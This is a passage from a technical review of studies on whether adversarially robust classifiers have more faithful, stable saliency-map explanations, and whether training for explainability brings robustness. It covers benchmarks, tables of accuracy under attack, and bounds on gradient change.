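Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, dealt with the unnatural inputs by retraining. They computed the gradient for every image in a dataset, kept only the share $k$ of pixels with the steepest slopes, and set the rest to zero. Then they trained a new network on these reduced images, so that blank areas were normal to it, and measured its accuracy. They did the same with the pixels that had the shallowest slopes, and took the difference:

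$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A positive result means the gradient ranks informative pixels above uninformative ones. A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative result means the ranking is backwards.

The gradients of ordinary networks did well on only one of the four datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they were mostly no better than a random ranking. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the results were negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new network than those with the smallest. Adversarially trained networks did much better on all four datasets, and training against larger changes to the images increased the difference.

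This is the best evidence from ordinary photographs that robust training improves more than how gradients look. However, the score shows which pixels help a new network find the right label, and the original network may have used others. Robust networks' gradients tend to trace the object, and pixels on the object would help almost any classifier, so a map could score well just by highlighting the object. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot be conclusive without knowing which features the model learned, so they built a dataset where this is known.

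Each image in BlockMNIST contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and a square with lines through it, which is the same for both classes. The digit is above the square in about half of the images and below it in the rest. Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their decisions, so both relied on the digit. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the square, while the robust networks' highlighted only the digit.

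Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted every place where a digit could appear in the dataset, even where the image at hand had none. They call this feature leakage. To check, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top, and the ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted only the digit.

A still simpler version shows how leakage arises. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, in a random position, is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. A classifier can get every case right by adding up the first five numbers. Its gradient is 1 in all five positions for every input. This correctly describes the effect of small changes, because raising any of the five would raise the sum. But only one of them produced the score, and the gradient does not identify it. Shah and colleagues trained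 ordinary networks on this data and found the same equal weighting. They also proved that, for an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, one of the solutions that ordinary training tends towards has this kind of gradient.

They left open why adversarial training helps, but the arithmetic of the small example suggests an answer. An attacker who may shift every number by 0.35 can move the sum by $5 \times 0.35 = 1.75$, more than enough to overturn a score of 1. A classifier that resists this attacker has to ignore small values, for instance by shrinking every number by 0.35 and treating anything smaller as zero:

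$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - 0.35,\; 0)$$

The attacker can reduce the true signal to 0.65, which still contributes 0.30, and can raise the empty positions to 0.35, which contributes nothing. For an unaltered input, the gradient of this classifier is 1 at the signal and zero everywhere else. When Shah and colleagues trained a network against changes of 0.35, its gradient picked out the signal. So the gradient became a better explanation because the model had changed, and small changes to the empty positions no longer affected its output.

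Switching to another explanation method can sometimes achieve the same result. For the plain sum, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives all the credit to the signal, because the other inputs are zero. This might not work on BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant square also has bright pixels. But the main results of Shah and colleagues concern plain gradients, so a lender or hospital that uses another method might gain less from robust training than these results suggest.

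### Three ways to train the same network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tested plain and integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each dataset they trained one network in the ordinary way, one adversarially, and a third adversarially with an extra block near the start. This block blurs the network's internal representation of the image and adds the blurred version back in. They hoped the blurring would make the explanations more stable. They then computed explanations for 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks had classified correctly.

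They tried to avoid unnatural inputs by filling in each removed pixel with an estimate from its surroundings, plus some noise. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and 1 if a single pixel has all the weight. The last column of the table shows how unstable the plain gradient is relative to the model's output, so lower is better.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity, gradient | Removal score, gradient | Removal score, integrated gradients | Output-side instability, gradient |
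|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 2.55 |
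| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets, though only slightly on ImageNette. Its effect on the removal score varied by dataset and method. For integrated gradients, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. It hardly changed for either method on Fashion-MNIST, and did not change for plain gradients on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be noise.

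Even the clear gains are hard to interpret, for the reason Crothers and colleagues gave. The scores come from different networks, and each may react differently to altered images. The ImageNette network's gain is particularly weak evidence that robustness helps, since the network classified only 12.2% of images correctly under attack. The gain may come from the same local smoothing that produced clear gradients in Aggarwal and colleagues' weakly robust network.

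For the last column, Bhusal and colleagues altered each image slightly without changing the decision, divided the relative change in the explanation by the change in the network's raw class scores, and kept the largest ratio they found. A higher ratio is worse, and adversarial training raised it on every dataset, for integrated gradients as well as plain ones. Blurring reversed part of the increase. But the maps of adversarially trained networks also stayed more alike when the researchers added random noise to the image. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training holds the raw scores steady, which makes the denominator smaller, so the ratio can rise even if the explanation changes no more than before. The result with noise is therefore the better guide to whether two similar images get similar maps.

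### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNette it lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, a large loss for so little resistance to attack. Tsipras and colleagues use a made-up example to show why accuracy often falls. Robust training discards weak patterns that help an ordinary classifier.

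How much accuracy a network loses through robust training depends on the set-up. Bhusal and colleagues trained their ImageNette network against pixel changes of at most 1/255, the limit at which Aggarwal and colleagues lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues allowed changes about three times as large as Aggarwal and colleagues' largest, and lost more accuracy.

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews studies in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy between classes. The classes that were already hard to recognise may lose the most accuracy, and a developer who looks only at overall accuracy will not notice this.

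### What 65 students preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw all three networks' maps for ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which network had produced which map. The students rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

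| Training | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the map from the network with blurring easiest to understand, 27% chose the one from the adversarially trained network, and 15% chose the one from the ordinary network. They often described the ordinary network's maps as too noisy. Some complained that the maps from plain adversarial training were sharp but left out parts of the object.

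These answers measure plausibility. The students could not check what the networks had used, so they could only judge whether a map matched their own idea of what matters in the picture. The missing parts they complained about do not necessarily make a map unfaithful, because a faithful map should leave out a shirt's sleeves if the network ignores them.

Adversarial training increased the students' trust in plain gradient maps far more than any measured improvement in faithfulness could justify. The trust rating rose by half, from 2.02 with ordinary training to 3.08 with adversarial training, while the removal score for the same kind of map went from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. If a robust network relied on something it should not, such as the background, these students would probably have trusted its clean map more than the noisy map of an ordinary network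 with the same fault.

### Text and tables

Images may be a favourable case because people and robust image networks both use edges and shapes. A row of financial records contains nothing comparable. Cresswell notes that in other kinds of data, robust features need not match patterns that people perceive, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful.

The results on text are mixed. Earlier researchers found that adversarial training raised the removal scores of language classifiers, but Crothers and colleagues report that the increase is not universal. By their own argument, both results are weak evidence about faithfulness because they compare different models. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) is more optimistic and uses robust training to make attributions more faithful. But it also trains the network's attention weights to agree with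 the attribution scores, so any improvement could come from that rather than from robustness.

*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (2022) tested the stability of explanations by comparing how words ranked in importance before and after an attack altered the text. The two rankings sometimes agreed less in networks given ordinary adversarial training than in those without it, for example in a network that sorts questions by type. This contradicts the image results, in which adversarial training made maps more stable against noise, although an attacker's changes are a harsher test than random noise.

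For tabular data, even basic measurements can be confusing. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, each with 83 features. For one very accurate model, the removal score was about 0.62 whether they removed the three highest-ranked features or 82 of them, and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence and conclude that the score was uninformative. But their formula gives a higher score when the prediction changes less, while they take a higher score to mean that the features matter more. Taken at face value, the flat result could equally mean that the top three features accounted for the whole effect.

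Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, tested adversarial training more directly, on networks that predict from students' clicks whether they will pass a course. Her main explanation method finds a counterfactual and scores each feature by its part in the change. On a large online course in signal processing, adversarial training cut the share of features that counted as important from 18% to 5%. Accuracy stayed at about 98% and did not fall on the three other large courses, so the loss of accuracy seen with images is not inevitable.

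Swamy also retrained each network five times with different random starting weights and measured how much the importance scores varied. On some courses the scores varied less after adversarial training, but there was no consistent benefit with LIME and SHAP, and on a small linear algebra course the scores varied more. This experiment measures agreement between retrained networks, not faithfulness, but it shows that a benefit found with one explanation method may disappear with another.

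### An explanation of a different model

Five of Swamy's ordinary networks for the signal processing course had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy was nearly the same, yet the time a student spent on videos in week ten had an importance score of 0.34 in one network and 0.00 in another. If the explanations were faithful, these networks made similarly accurate predictions in different ways, and an explanation of one would have been wrong about another.

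Adversarial training changes a network much more than new starting weights do, because it changes the goal of training. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, someone who used the robust classifier's map to explain the ordinary classifier would miss all the weak inputs that the ordinary one relied on.

The two networks often make different decisions. On ImageNette, the ordinary network classified 96.3% of the images correctly and the adversarially trained one 70.8%, so they must have disagreed on at least a quarter of them. A lender who replaces an ordinary network with a robust one may be able to give future applicants better explanations. But an explanation from the new network does not show why the old one refused an applicant, even if the new one would have refused her too.

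## Does making a model more explainable make it more robust?

The experiments so far started from a robust network and looked at its explanations. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suggested that improving a network's explanations might also make it more robust. Since attacks and saliency maps both use the input gradient, a network whose gradients make sense to people might be hard to attack.

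### Penalising steep gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez added a charge for steep gradients to the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \Big( L_\theta(x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L_\theta(x,y)\|^2 \Big)$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes steepness. They trained small networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, and compared them with adversarially trained networks. For adversarial training, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

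The gradient-penalised networks generally did best against adversarial examples that were built to fool other networks and involved large changes. Adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better when the changes were no larger than those they had been trained on. But the penalised networks also looked vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

They also asked 11 people to read digits that an attacker had altered until a network misclassified them. On MNIST, people agreed with the network's new label for 16.4% of the images altered to fool the penalised network and 2.0% of those altered to fool an ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. The study was small, but its results fit the earlier finding that following a robust network's gradients produces recognisable pictures.

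None of this shows that clearer gradients caused the robustness. The penalty only makes gradients shorter, and Etmann and colleagues later used the same penalty simply to make networks robust. The smoother function probably produced both the robustness and the clearer gradients.

### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

Some attacks fail only because the model has no gradient for them to follow. Suppose a lender's model rounds income to the nearest whole point and approves anyone with at least 2. It rejects an applicant with 1.4 points. The gradient at her income is zero because a tiny increase still rounds to 1. An attack that follows gradients therefore leaves her income unchanged, and the model looks perfectly robust, even though another 0.1 of a point would get her the loan.

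Ross and Doshi-Velez tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. One-step attacks on their distilled MNIST and notMNIST networks mostly failed because the gradients were too small for the computer to represent, so the attacks usually left the images unchanged. But adversarial examples built for other networks fooled the distilled networks as easily as undefended ones, and often more easily.

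A one-step attack also relies on the slope of the loss at the starting point, so it can fail when the loss curves. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) give two signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients: attacks don't become more successful when larger changes are allowed, or a one-step attack works better than a multi-step one. They checked their own defence for both signs and found neither.

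### Keeping the explanation stable

Boopathy and colleagues trained models to give stable explanations. They used class activation maps, which are heat maps that show which regions of an image support each class. The values in a map add up to the score for its class, which ties the map to the model's decision.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 5 for dog and 1 for cat. To turn the decision into "cat", an attacker has to close a gap of 4, by lowering one score, raising the other, or both. The values in the two maps must therefore change by at least 4 in total. In general, if $M_c(x)$ is the map for class $c$ and an attack changes the decision from class $a$ to class $b$,

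$$\tfrac12\Big(\|M_a(x)-M_a(x')\|_1 + \|M_b(x)-M_b(x')\|_1\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(f_a(x)-f_b(x)\big)$$

where the bars add up the absolute changes over the whole map. An attacker who flips a confident decision cannot hide this from both maps.

Their training loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest change in the maps that any permitted change to the image can cause. They weight the wrong classes by the network's confidence in them, because nobody knows which class an attacker will aim for. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and an attack of 200 steps, two versions of the method kept 27% and 29% accuracy, while their adversarially trained network kept 17%. That is a weak baseline, well below Mądry and colleagues' 46% at the same limit. On MNIST, at the size of change used in training, adversarial training did better, with 89% accuracy against 79% and 84.5% for the two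 versions.

The method still searches for the worst change to each image, so it is close to adversarial training with a different loss. Keeping the maps stable also keeps the scores stable, because the scores are sums of the maps. The gain comes from this stability, since the loss does not require the maps to be sensible and a network that always relied on the background could satisfy it. Stabilising only the map for the correct class left accuracy at 6.5%, as expected, because an attacker could still raise another class's score.

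### Training towards a chosen map

A better test of explainability is to tell the network what its gradient should look like. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, gave each training image a target map $t(x)$ and minimised

$$L_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \lambda_d \cos\big(g(x),\, t(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda_m \|g(x)\|$$

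where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the correct class's score. The second term rewards a gradient that points the same way as the target, and the third penalises its length. The best targets came from an adversarially trained network. Noack and colleagues averaged its gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and set the weaker values to zero.

They also ran a control in which they shuffled the pixels of every target map, so that the maps explained nothing but the rest of the training stayed the same. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under two 40-step attacks, one limited by straight-line distance and the other by the change to each pixel.

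| Training | No attack | Straight-line, 80/255 | Per pixel, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.01% |
| Penalty on gradient length, all classes | 85.41% | 58.96% | 2.51% |
| Shuffled maps | 85.70% | 58.20% | 1.87% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 1.84% |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training | 90.34% | 75.14% | 25.37% |

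Against the straight-line attack, training with shuffled maps raised accuracy by 46 points, and meaningful maps added less than 6, so nearly all of that gain must come from shorter gradients. Against the per-pixel attack, the shuffled maps did almost nothing, and the robust network's maps added 12 points, so shorter gradients cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, on MNIST, accuracy under attack fell as Noack and colleagues shuffled more of each map, even though the gradients became shorter.

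The good maps came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may just have copied which pixels that network relied on. Maps from an ordinary network, cleaned up in the same way, were no better than shuffled ones. Noack and colleagues reply that averaging over noisy copies of each image made the robust network's maps more readable and raised accuracy from 8.2% to 14.25%. But averaging also captures more of how that network behaves around each image, so the gain could still come from copying.

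Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, avoided the problem by taking their targets from sources that had never had robust training. They also left out the penalty on length and trained only on unaltered images. Their loss is

$$L_\theta(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, t_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

with a target $t_c(x)$ for every class $c$. The simplest targets point from the image towards some picture of class $c$. The best came from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change a noisy image $x_t$ to make it more typical of photographs in general, or of one class. Subtracting the first direction from the second leaves the change that makes the image look more like that class:

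$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x_t)$$

Ganz and colleagues tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes one using no gradients, so hidden gradients are unlikely to explain the results. These are their figures for CIFAR-10:

| Training | No attack | Straight-line, 0.5 | Per pixel, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
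| Towards the nearest picture of each class | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Towards one fixed picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Towards the diffusion model's direction | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel changes | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 43.53% accuracy under changes of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for adversarial training. Adversarial training is known to need a lot of data. Giving the alignment term more weight made the gradients more recognisable and the networks more robust.

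This is the best evidence that perceptually aligned gradients can bring robustness. However, the gradient's direction and smoothness are hard to separate, even without a penalty on its length. Consider again the two-pixel images that differ only in their first pixel, with the second always 0. A classifier with weights $(3, 4)$ gives the image $(2, 0)$ a score of 6, and the decision boundary is $6/5 = 1.2$ away. Aligning the gradient with the way real images vary changes the weights to $(3, 0)$. The score is still 6, but the boundary is now $6/3 = 2$ away. The second weight didn't help classify these images, but it let an attacker change the score by altering the second pixel. Removing it both aligned the gradient with the data and shortened it from 5 to 3.

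Ganz and colleagues' results with single-picture targets also suggest that robustness depends only partly on the quality of the explanation. With these targets, every gradient for "horse" points towards the same photograph of a horse, which hardly explains any particular decision. Yet they gave most of the protection that the diffusion targets gave against the straight-line attack. Better targets helped, especially against the per-pixel attack, so some of the gain depends on what the map contains.

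### Two methods from 2026

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine both ideas with adversarial training. Their loss has four parts:

- the ordinary classification loss
- a penalty if an attack changes the output or the heat map, which they compute with Grad-CAM, a generalisation of class activation maps
- a penalty if the heat map differs from a guide showing where the network ought to look
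- a term that trains on blends of two images of the same class and favours sparse maps.

The guide is a greyscale copy of the image. It needs no human labelling, but it marks bright areas as important, whether they belong to a dog or the wall behind it.

Chen and colleagues tested on four collections of everyday photographs and on animal pictures from camera traps at four locations. On Caltech101, the easiest collection, the full method was 98.23% accurate under attack, compared with 38.51% for ordinary training and 77.43% for the best competing method. The competing methods did not include the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives accuracy under attack on the other seven sets without the guide or without the adversarial part.

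| Test set | Ordinary | Guide, no adversarial part | Adversarial part, no guide | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 11.32% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 7.42% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 17.22% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 36.22% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 18.89% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 4.35% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
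| Location 100 | 12.13% | 26.64% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

Once the adversarial part was in place, adding the guide raised robustness by less than one point on Caltech101 and lowered it by seven points on Location 100. These results suggest that guiding where the network looks did not make it hard to fool. They do not rule out a benefit from explanation stability, because the version without the guide seems to have kept the penalty on unstable heat maps.

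The main attack took 10 steps and changed each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255. Chen and colleagues also tried FGSM, a version of it with momentum, and an attack that uses a diffusion model, with changes of up to 0.04. This is a reasonable range of attacks, but it does not include AutoAttack. Their network lost barely one point under attack on Caltech101, and it should be tested against a stronger attack before anyone relies on that figure.

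*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME during training. It flags a feature as spurious if the feature has a high LIME score that a reference network does not support, if the output is very sensitive to it, or if its score varies a lot between similar inputs. The method then masks the flagged features, penalises the network's gradients with respect to them, trains on adversarial examples made with FGSM, and repeats the cycle.

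On CIFAR-10, with changes of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), accuracy under an iterated attack rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 23.06% to 41.96%. Under FGSM at 0.03, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 21.95% to 50.05%. By the standards of the earlier studies, these attacks are weak or make only small changes. More importantly, the method includes adversarial training, and Wang and colleagues give no figures for adversarial training alone, so it is unclear how much LIME contributed, if anything.

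Some results are also odd. With changes of 0.01, the refined network classified about 91% of attacked images correctly when random noise was added, but only 73% without it. Noise should make the task harder, so the two tests may not have used comparable networks. The mathematical guarantee is also doubtful, because it counts small slopes on flagged features as zero. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, and an attacker who can change all of them can combine the effects of many small slopes.

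### When a small decision tree is robust

An inherently interpretable model offers a cleaner test, because it can be readable without being smooth. A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each step. Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether an applicant has at least 2 income points. If so, it approves anyone with at least 1 savings point, and if not, it requires 5. This tree is easy to read, but an applicant with 3 savings points is approved with 2.00 income points and rejected with 1.99.

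The lender could avoid this by putting the threshold in a gap between applicants. If nobody has between 1.5 and 2.5 income points, a threshold of 2 is at least half a point away from everyone. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, worked out when such gaps allow a tree to be small as well as accurate and robust. They scale every feature to lie between $-1$ and $1$, and call data $r$-separated if any two examples with different labels differ by at least $2r$ in some feature.

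With $d$ features, $r$-separated data always has a tree at most $6d/r$ levels deep that makes no training errors and is robust at the training points. But a tree can double in size with every level, so this one may be far too big to read. Sometimes no small tree is accurate. Suppose each feature is $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends on whether the number of $-1$s is odd or even. Examples with different labels are far apart, so a robust classifier is possible. But checking all the features except one gives no information about the label. With 20 features, a tree needs a size of more than 100,000 to be right just 60% of the time.

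Small trees become possible under the stronger condition that a weighted sum of the features separates the two classes with some margin $\gamma$. This guarantees that at least one feature predicts the label better than chance on its own. Moshkovitz and colleagues show that a common tree-growing algorithm can then reach any desired accuracy with a tree whose size does not depend on the number of features. That tree's first question may still be fragile, like the lender's.

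Their solution is a risk score, which adds up points for the conditions that a case meets. One of their scores predicts whether a bank's client will open an account after a marketing call. It starts at $-7$ and adds, for example, 4 points if the bank has called the client before and 4 if employment is falling. The prediction is yes if the total is above zero, so it is yes for a client who meets only these two conditions, whose total is 1. To make the score robust, they add a little noise to the training data, but not enough to mix the two classes.

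Classes in real data are rarely so well separated. In most of the datasets that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, they had to remove up to 12% of the examples to reach a separation of 0.05, and on average up to 7% more before a weighted sum could separate the classes. Even without removing examples, their risk scores were simpler and more robust than models from three other algorithms, with similar accuracy. But the guarantee does not cover the examples that prevent separation. In lending, these would often be borderline applicants, who have the most reason to dispute a decision.

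These models are robust because the data has gaps and the models' thresholds lie within those gaps. A law requiring interpretable models would not by itself make decisions harder to flip.

### Explanations as a debugging aid

Explanations might also help indirectly, by showing a developer that a model relies on something it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this when they introduced LIME. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its decisions to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students suggested snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. The study had no comparison group, and the planted cue was easy to see, so the result may not carry over to subtler faults.

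Once someone has found a bad cue, training can discourage the model from using it. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes gradient penalties that push a network to make its predictions for chosen reasons. For example, an expert can mark the background of an image as irrelevant, and the penalty then applies only to the gradients there.

Chen and colleagues measured how the quality of guidance affects accuracy. They trained their method on Caltech101 and tested it on the other three photograph collections, where backgrounds and viewpoints differ. Replacing the greyscale guide with human labels raised accuracy from 38.15% to 40.19% on LabelMe, from 39.04% to 45.44% on SUN09, and from 46.59% to 56.80% on VOC2007. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale guide lowered accuracy on all three. The rest of the training was the same each time, so the gains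 came from the guide's content rather than from a smoother function.

But these figures are for new photographs that no attacker has altered. A wolf classifier that no longer relies on snow will do better in summer, but a tiny change to the wolf's fur may still flip its decision. If the attacker exploits the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe, a developer looking at a noisy saliency map would not know what to remove.

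## Can a stable prediction have an unstable explanation?

Some researchers expect a model with stable predictions to have stable explanations too. Bob's loan refusal was a small counterexample, and a wavy function gives a stronger one. Suppose a model has a single input and the score

$$f(x) = 10 + 0.1\sin(100x)$$

The score stays between 9.9 and 10.1. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 5, no change to the input can alter a decision, so the model is infinitely robust. But the slope is $10\cos(100x)$, which ranges from $-10$ to 10. At $x = 0$, a slightly higher input raises the score steeply, and at $x = 0.0314$ it lowers the score just as steeply, although the score is 10 at both points.

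An unstable prediction can also have a stable explanation. If the score is $x$ and the decision is its sign, the gradient that serves as the explanation is 1 everywhere, but a tiny change to an input of 0.001 can flip the decision. Prediction robustness depends on how far the input is from the decision boundary, while the stability of a gradient depends on how quickly the slope changes. Neither guarantees the other, so only experiments can show whether real networks behave like the wavy function.

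### Two early demonstrations

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, slightly altered 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly, without changing the network's label. They compared the explanations before and after, using plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. When they randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels, the two explanations shared, on average, fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels with each method.

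Random noise changed the look of the maps less than that figure suggests. It reshuffled pixels within small areas but left the overall shape mostly intact, so a doctor looking at a scan would probably still see the same region highlighted. The reshuffling matters more when people rely on the exact ranking, as when a lender lists the top reasons for a refusal.

Changes designed to disturb the explanation altered it much more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck, but the network still classified the picture correctly. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb, but its explanations could still be altered.

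In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images to produce explanations they had chosen in advance. For each of six explanation methods, they altered 100 photographs so that each photograph's saliency map would match that of an unrelated one. An almost invisible change to a picture of a dog gave it the saliency map of a picture of a cat. The network's labels never changed, and its outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. In another example, the saliency map contained a sentence saying that it had been manipulated.

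These manipulations required access to the network's internals, so they show what a capable attacker could do, not what happens in ordinary use. They could still matter in a legal dispute. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) points out that a user could alter an input to make a decision appear to depend on a forbidden feature.

Ghorbani and colleagues don't blame the explanation method. As in Bob's case, both gradients are correct, and the maps differ because the network's slope changed. LIME has an additional problem because it draws a new random set of altered copies each time it runs, as Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* Two runs on the same loan form can therefore give a feature different scores, sometimes with opposite signs. Drawing more copies should reduce that kind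 of instability, but it can't help if the network's slopes change.

### Why curvature matters

A model with one layer shows what controls the change. It multiplies the inputs by weights $w$, adds up the results to get $s = \langle w, x\rangle$, and applies an activation function $H$, so that $f(x) = H(s)$. Its gradient is $H'(s)\,w$. When the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, and $s$ moves to $s'$, the gradient changes by

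$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| = |H'(s') - H'(s)|\,\|w\|$$

The slope $H'$ can change no faster than the largest curvature of the activation, $\max|H''|$, allows. And $s$ can move by at most $\|w\|$ times the change in the input. Together these give

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \;\le\; \max|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x' - x\|$$

Bhusal and colleagues used this bound to motivate the blurring block in their networks. It gives no limit for a ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp corner. The softplus function is a ReLU with the corner rounded off:

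$$H(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta s}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper, and the largest curvature is $\beta/4$. If the weights have length 2 and the input moves by 0.1, the gradient can change by at most $2.5 \times 4 \times 0.1 = 1.0$ with $\beta = 10$, and by at most $0.25 \times 4 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ with $\beta = 1$. The gradient in this model is never longer than 2, so these limits are half and a twentieth of its maximum length. Actual changes can come close to the limits. If $s$ moves from $-0.1$ to $0.1$, the gradient changes by 0.92 with $\beta = 10$ and by 0.10 with $\beta = 1$.

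This model is too simple to show a gradient changing direction. Its gradient always points along $w$ and changes only in length, so a saliency map rescaled to a fixed brightness would look the same throughout. In a network with more layers, the gradient can also change direction as units switch on and off. This happens even in the loan model, because the lower of two numbers equals $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. When a tenth of a point moves from Bob's savings to his income, he crosses the ReLU's corner, and his gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$.

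For a deep network, Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) replace the activation's curvature with the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the score. The gradient can change by at most the largest size of the Hessian times the length of the path between the two inputs. They prove that, for a network with smooth activations, the sizes of the weights in each layer and the curvature of the activations limit the Hessian's size.

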